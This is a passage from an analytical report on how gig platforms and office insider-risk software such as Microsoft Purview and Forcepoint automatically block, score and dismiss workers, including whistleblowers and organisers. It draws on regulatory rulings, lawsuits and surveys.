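Foodinho's records show the process in the most detail. The company called a suspension a "block" if the rider could end it by doing something specific, and called closing an account "deactivation". Software automatically blocked riders for reasons such as an expired document, missed training, an accident at work or holding too much of customers' cash. Staff could lift the block once the rider had sent the right document or paid in the cash.

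The company suspended the rider's account and sent an email saying that it suspected fraud or another breach and that the rider had six days to respond. The operations team considered any reply and then restored or closed the account. If the rider didn't reply, the company emailed a termination letter after the sixth day. A rider who was in hospital or had missed the first email could therefore lose the account without anyone hearing their explanation.

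In 2022 Foodinho closed 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861. About 36,500 couriers made at least one delivery that year, so for every 100 active couriers it closed roughly 17 accounts and imposed about 150 blocks. These ratios are rough because some people had more than one account and some of the closed accounts may have been dormant.

On other platforms, a block can become permanent because the worker fails to complete a corrective step, or because the platform wrongly concludes that they failed to. Shipt, a US grocery delivery service, told a worker in Austin that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course anyway because it seemed easier than appealing. Five days later Shipt deactivated her for not taking it, and she had to repeat it twice before the company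 reinstated her.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with it on the case, which began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's summary of the findings, *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The Dutch regulator said persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal without any human involvement.

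Uber is appealing. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers lost income.

### The message to a dead rider

The Italian investigation began with the death of Sebastian Galassi, a rider who had a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while delivering for Foodinho. On the morning of 3 October a manager told an employee to disable his account so that nobody else could use it. The software required a reason, but death was not on the list, so the employee chose "other". Glovo's system then sent Galassi a standard message expressing regret that "your account has been deactivated for failure to comply with Terms and Conditions".

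Foodinho called this a human error. Garante Privacy disagreed, because the system sent the same message whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason. The manager had also told the employee to do "as for the others", so the regulator inferred that the company had handled similar cases the same way before.

The message could also mislead living riders, because it presented the closure as final and did not mention that they could respond, although other emails gave riders six days to do so. If riders believed the closure was final, they had no reason to reply, and the company treated silence as grounds for closing the account.

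Foodinho argued that it could not avoid standard messages because it had signed up more than 120,000 couriers since 2016. The regulator accepted standard wording but said the messages had to vary with the situation and explain how to reverse the decision. By February 2024 the company had drafted new messages, but it had not introduced them when the regulator ruled in November.

### How much people reviewed at Foodinho

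The company said its operations team manually checked the data before closing an account. It submitted an expert report to prove this, but the experts had counted only 3,768 deactivations between March and December 2022. The daily rate of deactivations in the inspectors' data was nearly 40% higher, and staff also had to handle the blocks.

Foodinho produced no evidence of what its reviewers considered or how much discretion they had. This is a stronger reason to doubt the reviews than volume alone, because a large team could examine the roughly 165 closures and blocks a day. Staff at outside call centres also closed many accounts, and the company could not show that it had given them instructions for doing so. The regulator concluded that, for at least some of the fraud rules, the company had not shown any meaningful human role.

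### The score that rationed shifts

Foodinho also gave every rider an "excellence score" from 0 to 5. According to the company, a low score never closed an account in Italy. The software listed "bad rating" as a possible reason for a block, but the company said it did not use this option, and removed it in February 2024. The score determined who could book shifts first when the company released them on Mondays and Thursdays.

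Four measures went into the score, calculated over the last 28 days on which the rider had used the platform. Their weights varied by city, and in Florence they were:

- number of orders delivered, 45%
- customer ratings, 33%
- work during the busiest hours, 17%
- booked shifts that the rider missed without cancelling, 5%.

The company then stretched each measure so that the lowest rider in the city got 0 and the highest got 5. For a rider with a raw value *x*, the result was

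5 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If every rider in a city had between 4 and 5 points, a rider with 4 points ended up with 0 and one with 4.5 ended up with 2.5. Small differences between good riders could become large ones, and somebody always came last. The company later proposed to drop this step.

In Rome and Milan some shifts filled up every day, so a rider with a low score could lose work without any suspension to appeal against. Customer ratings were hard to dispute because riders could see their thumbs up and thumbs down but not which orders they came from. A score that counts missed shifts can also penalise strikers, as an Italian court ruled in a 2020 case about Deliveroo's system.

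The inspectors also found a second score that Foodinho said it had not known about. Glovo's software calculated a separate "rating" for Italian riders, although the business model that used it did not operate in Italy. Since 2021 the app had assigned everyone a value of 4.5. The rating did riders no obvious harm, but it suggests that a local company may not know everything its parent's software records about its workers.

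Eurofound (2024) puts the fine at €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, or about €140 per courier. The fine covered many breaches besides the deactivations, so the amount is weak evidence of how seriously the regulator took any one of them.

### When face checks reject the right person

Platforms use face checks to detect people working on somebody else's account. The worker takes a selfie, and software compares it with a stored photograph. Human Rights Watch found that Uber, Lyft, Shipt, Instacart, DoorDash and Amazon Flex all use these checks. When the software fails to recognise the genuine account holder, engineers call the error a false negative. This report calls it a false positive because the system has wrongly flagged the worker as an impostor.

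In 2019 a US federal standards laboratory found that commercial facial recognition algorithms failed to recognise darker-skinned people and women more often than lighter-skinned people and men. It also warned that errors rise as image quality falls, so couriers who take selfies outdoors at night may go unrecognised more often.

An app crash can count as a failed face check, even though the software never compared the faces. At Foodinho, bugs closed the app during the check, and the system recorded each crash as a failed attempt. The company admitted that this could have led to unjustified blocks and stopped the checks in July 2022. It began testing them again in February 2023, asking the riders involved for a selfie once a day. In its 2024 ruling, the regulator ordered Foodinho to stop using riders' biometric data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling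 in investigation into Foodinho for privacy violations*.

Daily checks make even a small error rate important. Suppose that the software wrongly rejects one genuine selfie in 1,000, and that a courier works 250 days a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

If the software fails five times as often for another group of couriers, their chance is about 71%. These rates are invented, but they show how a difference of less than half a percentage point per check can become a large difference in who loses work. Letting people retake the selfie helps if the light was poor, but much less if the software has trouble with a particular person's face.

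Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, started working for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in 2019. According to The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*, the platform regularly asked him for new selfies because it did not recognise him, although his appearance had not changed. Uber Eats removed him from the app in 2021. That October, he brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, with funding from his union and Britain's equality regulator.

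The case took more than two years and never reached a full hearing. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*, reports that Uber tried to have the claim struck out, but the judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in 2023. Manjang amended his claim three times as Uber disclosed more about its checks, according to Biometric Update. Uber said people took part in the checks, but Manjang alleged that nobody had reviewed his. The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, by which time Manjang was working for Uber Eats again.

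Because the case was settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was biased or whether a person had looked at his photographs. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain also documented at least 35 Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, apparently because of face-check errors. Its list cannot be used to estimate how often the checks fail, because it leaves out drivers who passed and those who never contacted the union.

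### What surveys of deactivated workers can show

Between December 2022 and March 2023, Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas. It designed the questionnaire with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association. The association hired a local platform worker in each of three cities to recruit participants online and hand out flyers at restaurants, supermarkets and other places where drivers wait for work. Respondents had to have worked for a ride, food or grocery app for at least a month, and each received a $15 gift card.

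Of the 1,028 people who opened Human Rights Watch's survey, 476 answered at least one question. The organization kept 127 responses after removing ineligible people, suspected fraudulent entries and outliers. Forty of the 127, or 31%, said a platform had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those said the company had eventually cleared them. A third had received no explanation, and more than a third could not work out how to appeal. Half of all respondents were "fearful" or "very fearful" of deactivation.

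Human Rights Watch itself warns that the results do not represent all platform workers in Texas. The trouble lies in how people came to take part. If deactivated workers were four times as likely as others to respond, perhaps because they had a grievance, a true rate of only 10% would produce the survey's result:

(0.10 × 4) / (0.10 × 4 + 0.90) ≈ 31%.

The survey could also underestimate the deactivation rate. Drivers who have been permanently removed from a platform no longer wait at the airport for passengers, so a recruiter with flyers may never meet them. If deactivated workers were half as likely to respond as other workers, the true rate would be about 48%. A larger survey with the same recruitment method would have the same problem.

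Missing the people who never regained access to the platform would also inflate the share who said the company had cleared them. That share is based on fewer than 20 people. Still, their answers show that platforms sometimes deactivate workers and later find no wrongdoing, and that some of these workers never learn why they were deactivated.

A better survey would start from a complete list of workers. For a study of pay, researchers sent a questionnaire to every driver registered with New York City's taxi regulator, and about 8,200 replied. Even then, people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. Platforms' own records don't depend on who replies, so the Foodinho counts are a better guide to how often a company closes accounts, though not to how often it closes them wrongly.

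### When immediate suspension is justified

Platforms argue that they sometimes have to act before anyone can investigate. A stranger using a borrowed account may have no licence, insurance or background check. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes Uber's face check as a safety feature that Uber also uses to meet its UK licensing requirements. Foodinho said it adopted face checks after talks with the authorities about *caporalato*, the exploitation of workers by illegal middlemen. It conceded that the checks could not prevent this on their own, but called them an effective deterrent.

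These are serious reasons, but they do not apply equally to every trigger. Under the earlier test, suspending a worker before a review is justified only if *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*. The result differs from trigger to trigger because the harm prevented (*H*) and the harm to an innocent worker (*C*) vary so much.

A passenger's report of an assault easily justifies a short suspension. If *H* is 100 times *C*, suspending the driver before investigating is right whenever the chance of guilt, *p*, is above about 1%. The platform still has to investigate, because the passenger may have been the attacker. Uber recorded 24,000 assaults and threatened assaults against its drivers between 2017 and 2020.

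A dispute over fares is different. Suppose that a dishonest driver gains €50 a day from detours, an honest one would lose €100 a day if suspended, and a review takes three days. *H* is then €150 and *C* is €300, so the platform should suspend first only if it is more than two-thirds certain of fraud. It could instead hold back the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working.

Low ratings are even less urgent. They build up over many orders, and one more day of mediocre service rarely does serious harm. If a rating is low because passengers have reported dangerous driving, those reports are the reason to act. Threatening workers over their ratings can make the work more dangerous. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their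 ratings and put their accounts at risk.

Failed face checks fall in between. An impostor poses a greater risk when carrying passengers than when carrying meals, but in both cases a person can compare two photographs in minutes. A platform with enough reviewers on duty can stop an impostor without suspending a genuine worker for more than part of a shift.

Many automatic blocks also have milder alternatives. A platform can warn riders weeks before a document expires. Foodinho blocked riders who held too much cash. Its software already took a rider's cash into account when assigning orders, so the company could presumably have given these riders only orders that customers had paid for online.

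Passenger safety does not justify permanently closing an account without review. A suspended driver can no longer harm passengers through the app, so the platform can take another week to hear the driver's side without endangering anyone. An innocent driver loses a week's income during that delay, unless the platform pays for the time.

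## What does the evidence from corporate offices show?

A gig platform that blocks an account cuts off the worker's income at once. The office software with the fullest public documentation first stops an employee from copying a file or opening an application, and the employee stays in the job on full pay. Any suspension or dismissal comes later, after people have investigated. The evidence about offices is also weaker, because most of it comes from the companies that sell the software. Their documents show what the software can do, but not how often employers use it.

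### How Microsoft Purview scores an employee

Microsoft Purview is a set of data security products for organisations that use Microsoft 365, the company's package of email, documents and chat. Its insider-risk tool uses the logs that Microsoft 365 already keeps, according to Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management*. An employer can add data from its personnel system, building passes, web browsers and employees' computers.

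Purview does not score an employee's activity under a policy until a triggering event occurs or someone adds that person by hand. Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates* lists the triggering events for each type of policy, and several come from personnel records. A resignation or termination date starts scoring under the template for data theft by departing staff. A poor performance review, an improvement plan or a change in job level starts scoring under the template for leaks by "risky users". A message can also start scoring under that template if other Microsoft software classifies it as potentially threatening, harassing or discriminatory, and nobody has to review that classification first.

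Microsoft reasons that such events put people under stress, which can change how they behave, though it says most people don't respond maliciously. The template was called "Data leaks by disgruntled users" when Microsoft previewed it in July 2020 (Redmond Channel Partner, 2020). Microsoft has since renamed it, but its list of requirements still referred to "disgruntlement indicators" in 2025. A manager who writes a harsh review can therefore bring the employee under security scrutiny, intentionally or not.

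Purview then looks for risk indicators, such as downloading documents, emailing people outside the organisation or copying files to a USB stick. It gives activities a severity score, and 67 to 100 counts as high. Activity above the person's usual level for that day can raise the score. The software also links actions into sequences, for example when someone downloads a set of files, sends them out and deletes the originals.

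Finally, the tool assigns a risk level. Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* gives the conditions that apply if an employer chooses the quick setup, which covers all staff:

| Risk level | What the employee must have done | Response to attempts to share sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated | At least three high-severity sequences that could take data out of the organisation | Block |
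| Moderate | At least two high-severity activities | Record only |
| Minor | At least one high-severity activity | Record only |

By default, the software looks back over seven days. It counts ten risky downloads on one day as a single "insight", so downloads from a single day do not normally get somebody rated an elevated risk.

An employer can choose which staff a policy covers, which indicators count and where the thresholds lie. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes this as effectively customising the risk scores. Two employees who did the same thing at different companies could therefore get different risk levels. An employee who learned only that their level was "elevated" would not know what they had supposedly done.

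### What adaptive protection blocks

Microsoft (2023) introduced adaptive protection, which ties automatic restrictions to an employee's risk level. The employer can set it to show a warning, impose a block that the employee can override, or impose one they can't. One type of restriction stops the employee from saving or sharing sensitive data. Another stops them from opening applications, and the quick setup applies it to all Office 365 apps for anyone at the elevated risk level. The software also keeps for 120 days anything the employee deletes from the main document and email stores.

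The quick setup begins in a test mode that records what it would have blocked. Once an administrator switches to enforcement, restrictions become fully automated employment actions, because nobody has to approve each one.

Suppose an employee has resigned and is handing over her work. On three days in one week, she downloads a client's folder and emails it to the outside accountant who will cover her job. She rarely sends out so many files, so each sequence might well score above 67. Purview would then raise her to the elevated risk level and stop her from sharing sensitive files, although she was doing what her manager had asked.

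A risk level lasts seven days by default, but an employer can set any period from 5 to 30 days. Meeting the conditions again during that time extends the period. In this example, a block on sharing files delays the handover, but the employee can do other work. If the employer also enforces the rule on applications, she can't open her email and is in nearly the same position as someone on paid suspension. But she has no suspension letter, and she may not have the right to a hearing that her employer's disciplinary procedure would give someone who was formally suspended.

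### From a blocked account to a dismissal

The alert behind a block can lead to dismissal, although the block itself does not. Purview puts each new alert in a queue marked "Needs review". A reviewer either dismisses the alert or opens a case, which collects a timeline of the employee's activity and the related files and emails. If the breach looks accidental, the reviewer can send a reminder of the rules. In serious situations, they can pass the case to Microsoft's eDiscovery tool, which legal teams use to preserve and search documents and messages. Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management* describes much the same process, in which signals and scoring lead to an investigation and staff then "escalate, notify, or take remediation steps". Any decision to discipline or dismiss someone is made outside the software.

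The investigation can also turn up something unrelated to the alert. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) reproduces a Microsoft demonstration in which an employee is suspected of stealing intellectual property. The screen shows 25 "risky activities" over several months and a case score of 91 out of 100. The timeline includes copying and printing files, but also the use of "offensive language". The case file also records an earlier breach of personnel rules. An employee could be innocent of the theft and still lose their job over an old message. The dismissal letter would cite the message, and the employee might never learn that a risk score had led investigators to it.

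Purview's user activity reports let staff with the right permissions examine a named person's activity over a chosen period without needing a risk score or assigning that person to a policy. This is useful when a colleague has reported something suspicious, but a company that already wants a reason to dismiss someone can also use the reports to search that person's activity for a breach.

Microsoft recommends closer inspection and "more aggressive risk scoring" for certain groups, including people with a history of risky activities. If an employer counts unproven alerts as part of that history, one false alert makes the software more likely to flag the same person again. Christl writes that reviewers may also come to distrust an employee whose name keeps appearing, even if every accusation is wrong.

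### What the vendors' own documents say

Christl's study is the most detailed public account of these products. He wrote it for Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, and based it on the vendors' software documentation, training videos and marketing materials. He warns that such sources can be ambiguous and incomplete, and that how employers configure and use the systems remains largely unclear. A fund of Vienna's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, supported the work. That may have influenced which features he emphasised, but he quotes the vendors' own material and cites it.

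Besides Microsoft, the study examines Forcepoint, an American cybersecurity company, but only its products up to late 2023. Forcepoint then sold its government business, now called Everfox, which by August 2024 appeared to be selling the systems Christl had studied.

Forcepoint's software used ready-made models to rank the employees who had behaved most suspiciously over the last 24 hours. Some models covered ordinary security problems, such as unusual logins or large data transfers. Others assessed an employee's mood, finances or diligence. One looked for signs of financial distress in people's messages, another for time spent on tasks unrelated to work, and a third for employees who were talking to fewer colleagues than before. The official keyword list for "negative sentiment" included "anger", "disappointed" and "mockery". Forcepoint recommended that monitoring "should include all employees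 at a company".

One of Forcepoint's models was named "Whistleblowing". Forcepoint grouped it with corporate espionage under "Illicit Workplace Behavior" and said it detected a person in contact with media websites and "showing signs of willingness to leak company information". Examples of insider threats in a 2017 company presentation included a disgruntled employee who had had a "huge fight with the boss" and "internal activists" who leak to journalists. The model was offered as a way to find whistleblowers, who can also look like data thieves in activity logs when nobody is searching for them.

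Microsoft takes a more cautious tone in its documents, suggesting that employers focus on employees with a "predisposition" to break company policy who have been through a stressful event and then behave unusually. But an employer can write its own rules and train a custom message classifier with as few as 50 samples of the kind of text it wants to find. Christl concludes that an employer could quite easily set up a policy that detects workplace organising or complaints about working conditions. He infers this from the software's features and does not identify an employer that has done so.

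Microsoft also encourages customers to switch on more of these tools. Its dashboard gives each organisation a compliance score, which rises by up to 12 points for setting up the insider-risk tool and up to 9 for setting up message monitoring. A security manager who is judged on that score has a reason to enable both. But in 2022, after a public outcry, Microsoft stopped rolling out a classifier meant to identify employees who planned to leave.

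The study includes one document from an employer, a September 2020 Amazon advertisement for an intelligence analyst to work on topics including "labor organizing threats against the company". It asked for experience with large data analytics software. After Christl drew attention to the advertisement on Twitter, Amazon withdrew it and published a version without the most problematic phrases. The advertisement is good evidence that Amazon's security unit treated organising as a threat, but it does not establish that the company scored individual employees for organising.

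### Dismissals based on activity data

Xsolla, which processes payments for video games, provides the clearest example of office dismissals based on activity data. In August 2021, a letter from its founder and chief executive, Aleksandr Agapitov, to about 150 employees, most of them in the Russian city of Perm, was leaked. According to the translation in Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021), his big data team had analysed their activity in email, chats, documents, dashboards and two project management programs. It had then "tagged you as unengaged and unproductive employees". WN Hub's *Xsolla laid off about 150 employees* reports that the company confirmed both the dismissals and the letter.

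Agapitov later gave a different reason at a press conference, saying he was cutting staff because the company was no longer growing by 40%, according to WN Hub's *Xsolla attributed the layoffs to a slowdown in growth*. The two explanations are compatible, since slower growth could explain why Xsolla wanted fewer people and the activity data could explain how it chose them.

The letter also told employees that they were "not always present at the workplace" when working remotely. Activity in a few programs is a poor measure of presence at work, because someone who spends a morning on the phone to a client, or working through a problem on paper, leaves no trace in a chat log. Employees said they had not known how the company measured their performance, WN Hub reports, so they could not have pointed out such gaps beforehand. One dismissed programmer sued for reinstatement, lost pay and a million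 roubles in damages.

It is less clear how much the dismissals depended on the software. Agapitov suggested in an interview with Forbes Russia that 60 of the recipients might keep their jobs, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Xsolla lays off 150 staff members*. If so, the tag was not final for everyone. The AI Incident Database notes that the company used big data analytics, which is not the same as AI. That distinction matters less to an employee who wants to contest the result than whether anyone checked the tags against the work people had done.

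More recent cases are harder to assess because the facts are still in dispute. Meta denies the claim, described earlier, that AI-assisted scores shaped its 2026 job cuts. In New Jersey, a remote worker named Glennis Von Sander-Timinski is suing Sutherland Healthcare Solutions. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports her allegation that the software photographed her through her webcam about 160 times per eight-hour shift. Her doctor had linked the monitoring to anxiety and flare-ups of lupus. She says the company dismissed her after she refused the monitoring, which would mean she lost her job for objecting to surveillance rather than because of a score.

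Activity data can also affect people's work without them losing their jobs. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. She often needed interpreters for patients who spoke little English, which would make appointments longer, but a simple count does not show why.

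### Searching for the source of a leak

Some employers may use AI to look for the source of a leak after it happens. OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the text of news articles about the company to a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and suggests possible sources by showing who had access. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* bases this account on a February 2026 article in The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

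A search of this kind produces a list of people who could have leaked the information. If 40 employees could open a document and one of them leaked it, then judging by access alone, each has a 2.5% chance of being the source. Investigators would need other evidence to narrow the list, such as a message to a reporter, and they would probably look for it first among people they already distrusted.

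### The security case

Employers have good reasons to monitor some of what their staff do. Device monitoring, for example, helped the Metropolitan Police prove its case against the head of its volunteer branch. People who are about to leave may still have access to customer lists or designs that a competitor would value. Hospitals have legal duties to protect patients' records, and it's hard to see how they could notice a nurse looking up a neighbour's file without logging who opens each record. Christl, though critical of these products, accepts that protecting an organisation from cyberattacks, data loss and crime "is not optional", and that the law partly requires it. He also accepts closer monitoring may be justified for some people, such as a server administrator whose account attackers would want.

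Acting quickly can also be justified, and a brief block on bulk downloads easily passes the earlier test for suspensions. Blocking every Office application for a week is much harder to justify, because it does far more harm to an innocent employee and often adds little protection once the person can no longer send files out.

These arguments support logging access to sensitive data and reacting to unusual transfers. They give much weaker support to scoring people because of a bad review or an angry email. Theft is rare, and employers would need evidence that these events predict it well enough to justify the false accusations. One of Microsoft's demonstration screens shows a scan of 23,000 employees in which 1.3%, about 300 people, had performed "potential data leak activities". Most of them would probably turn out to have done nothing wrong. The figures are illustrative, but Microsoft has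 described the data on unusual behaviour from a related security product as "notoriously very noisy".

### How far the safeguards bind an employer

Microsoft says that it built Purview with "privacy by design". The protections are real, but the employer controls most of them.

| Safeguard | What it does for employees | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | Reviewers see a code instead of a name | Show real names to chosen roles |
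| Separate roles | Analysts see alerts, and only investigators see the content of files and messages | Put all reviewers in one group with full access |
| Automatic expiry | A risk level ends when a reviewer dismisses the alert | Turn expiry off |
| Test mode | The quick setup records restrictions without imposing them | Switch to enforcement |
| Audit log | The system records who viewed or changed what | Decide who reads the log, but not disable it |

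Pseudonyms can stop a bored analyst from looking up a colleague, and they may make the first review of an alert fairer. They offer less protection against a manager who already has someone in mind, because people with the right permissions can still find the name. The quick setup hides names in the insider-risk tool, but Microsoft notes that the data loss and access controls, which carry out the blocks, show them.

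Separate roles in Microsoft Purview limit how many people can read an employee's messages. Yet Microsoft describes using a single group with full access as the "easiest way to quickly get started", and a small company may never switch to separate roles. If staff export alerts to another system, Purview's permissions no longer apply to the copies.

The expiry setting could do the most direct harm to someone a reviewer has cleared. By default, dismissing the alert or closing the case also removes the risk level. If that option is turned off, the risk level and its restrictions can remain even though the reviewer found nothing wrong.

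The audit log is the strongest of these protections because an employer cannot switch it off. It could show, for instance, that a manager had opened an employee's records before any alert existed. But the employee would have to know that the log existed and persuade the company to produce it or a court to order its release. Christl argues that auditing protects employees only if their representatives or someone independent of management does it.

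Some monitoring vendors have also let data leave the employer's control. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers recorded 121 instances of nine monitoring platforms sending worker data to outside companies, including Meta. Bussewitz adds that the data included names and email addresses and that the programs did not clearly disclose the practice. Even an employer with careful access controls could have exposed its staff's data this way.

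The law can restrict monitoring that the software allows. According to Microsoft's documentation for a related product, some organisations may not monitor staff in certain countries. It gives the example of a company that monitors employees in the United States but hides the activity of those in Germany. Two colleagues on the same team could therefore face very different monitoring under the same software. In countries where employees have works councils, which are elected bodies that employers must consult on some decisions, Christl advises the councils to negotiate before a company installs such a system. They can ask which data the company needs and for which employees, and have it turn off keystroke recording except for people who handle highly sensitive material. If the agreement also gives the council access to the audit log, the council can check whether the employer keeps to those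 terms.

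## How can a risk score punish people who raise concerns?

Forcepoint built its "Whistleblowing" model to find employees who might leak to the press. A score can also harm people who raise concerns even if nobody designed it to find them. It may count behaviour that often accompanies complaining, or come from a model trained on past retaliation. Managers can enforce a neutral score selectively, make it stricter for someone who has complained, or search its records for a minor breach to justify punishment.

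### When a complaint looks like misconduct

An employee who wants to report wrongdoing usually needs evidence, so she copies documents. She may then send them to a regulator, a lawyer or a union official at an address outside the company. Insider-risk software counts both the copying and the sending. One of Microsoft's indicators adds up what a person has sent out over the last 30 days and assigns a risk score if the total is unusual for the organisation or for people in similar jobs. An accountant who spends a month collecting invoices for a fraud investigator could easily exceed the usual total.

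Other indicators depend on tone. Microsoft lists "emotional outbursts" and "failure to take criticism" among the signs of stress that its software can look for in messages. A nurse who messages her manager for the third time, in capital letters, that the ward is short-staffed might match both descriptions. Strikes cause a similar problem for attendance scores, which count strike days as unexcused absences unless the employer removes them.

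Sometimes complaints go into the score. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaked Amazon tool that ranked Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionising, based partly on calls to human resources and recorded safety violations. The tool did not rate individual workers.

Most people who show these signs are harmless. SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024), written for the US securities industry, says the only signals before an insider attack are often "commonly exhibited human behaviors". One remedy is to act only when two kinds of sign appear together. *Insider Threat Indicators*, a page on the security training site CyberDefenders, says a documented grievance or a mass download is weak evidence alone, but "together they are a case".

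Looking for employees who show two warning signs works best if the signs are unrelated. Suppose that 2% of honest employees have a grievance on file and 1% download a lot of documents in a given month. If the two are unrelated, one honest employee in 5,000 does both. But some people download documents because of their grievance. If one in five of those with a grievance does so, one honest employee in 250 shows both signs, and all of these employees have complained.

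### An example of unequal false flags

The invented company from earlier has 50,000 workers and a score that wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If 500 employees have reported a concern and all of them are innocent of theft, the score would wrongly flag about five. If their copying and their emails to outsiders raise the rate to 5%, it would flag 25. This can happen even if nobody enters the reports into the system and no manager knows who made them.

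The company would have trouble noticing those 20 extra flags, because they raise the false-flag rate among all honest employees only from 1% to about 1.04%. To find the difference, it would have to compare people who reported concerns with people who did not, which means linking confidential reports to security data. A vindictive manager could do a lot of harm with the linked data, so someone independent would have to make the comparison.

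Models with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in how often they wrongly flag people for investigation. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests how well AI models detect insider threats in simulated company data. Two older models received the same score for their final verdicts, but when choosing whom to investigate, one had a false-positive rate of 2.1% and the other 81.3%.

Leaving out sensitive information would not remove the overlap. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 sources, lists resentment towards the employer among the characteristics of malicious insiders. It recommends limiting indicators to work-related behaviour and excluding personality traits, protected status and personal activities. This would probably help the nurse with the angry message, but it would not help the accountant, because copying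 invoices is work-related behaviour.

### Learning from past retaliation

A model that learns from past cases needs examples of misconduct, but an employer seldom knows for certain who was guilty, so it may use its disciplinary record instead. If some of the people in that record lost their jobs for complaining, the model learns to find others like them.

Suppose 12 nurses at a hospital group copied the staffing rotas of wards other than their own. Ten did it to show a regulator that the wards were short-staffed, and the group dismissed them for misusing records. The other two kept their jobs. A simple model trained on these cases would put the chance of misconduct at 10 in 12, or 83%, for the next nurse who copies another ward's rota. The managers who dismissed the ten may have left years ago, and the people who now run the model may not know that the dismissals were retaliation.

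The way researchers classify cases can have the same effect. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on insider threats, follows existing classifications and puts whistleblowers under "malicious insider threat". It acknowledges that whistleblowers usually act out of loyalty to society, and says it takes no side on the ethical question. But a model trained on cases sorted this way would treat whistleblowers and thieves as the same kind of threat.

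The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* lists "Learn From Past Insider Threat Incidents" as a best practice, and the *Insider Threat Study* (2018) from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, recommends using lessons from incidents in planning. This is sensible if someone first checks what happened in each incident. A worker can rarely show that this check was missed, because doing so would require access to the training data and old disciplinary files.

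### What a hostile manager can do with a score

Scores often produce more flags than anyone can investigate. Gelman and colleagues describe how security staff can miss important alerts among the many that have little value. Somebody has to choose which alerts to open, and a manager who wants to get rid of a complainant can suggest starting with that person's alerts.

Managers can also apply penalties selectively. Say two warehouse workers each have 35 minutes off task, and both explain that they were looking for a supervisor. The manager accepts one worker's explanation but gives a warning to the other, who has been circulating a petition about the heat. The scanner data are accurate in both cases, and the written rule calls for a warning at 35 minutes.

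Someone with access to the settings can make the software score an employee more harshly after a complaint, for example by adding them to one of the priority groups that Microsoft's software scores more aggressively. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize user groups for Insider Risk Management policies*, the administrator has to name the group but can leave its description blank. The administrator can also restrict who sees the group's alerts, which protects a confidential project but leaves fewer colleagues to notice misuse.

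Employers can also adjust the thresholds. In Microsoft's example, ten risky events in a day have a lower impact on the score, 20 a medium impact and 30 a higher one. An engineer who shares 25 files a day with a contractor falls into the middle band. If an administrator lowers the top threshold for her team to 20, she moves into the highest band for the same work. Employers can also list email domains for the software to ignore. Listing regulators and unions would protect employees who write to them, but an employer can also use the feature to count only emails to the listed domains.

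In jobs with individual targets, a manager can retaliate by raising a worker's target. Reiber and colleagues write that employers often retaliate against organisers by giving them increasingly difficult tasks, so that they leave or provide grounds for dismissal. Their study draws on 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and deliberately leaves out employers' statements. It is better evidence of how the tactic works than of how often employers use it.

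A manager may not need to change anything to punish a worker whose records already contain a breach. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, writing in 2026 for two US advocacy groups, point out that monitoring systems record technical violations and missed quotas that many workers will have at some point. These give an employer a legitimate-sounding reason to single out an organiser.

How easily a manager can find such a breach depends on how long the employer keeps its records. Suppose that a careful worker does something wrong on 2% of shifts, such as coming back three minutes late from lunch. In a month of 21 shifts, the chance of at least one recorded breach is

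1 − 0.98²¹ ≈ 35%.

Over a year of 250 shifts it is more than 99%. Frerick and colleagues write that an employer can also store records of workers' protected activity and act on them months later, when the worker may no longer connect the punishment with the complaint.

### Retaliation and unintended harm

The manager who warns only the worker with the petition is retaliating, but the hospital's model could penalise people who complain even if the staff who run it have nothing against them. Frerick and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which scheduling or productivity software happens to penalise the informal conversations and overlapping shifts that workers usually rely on to organise, so a worker could be harmed without anyone having singled them out.

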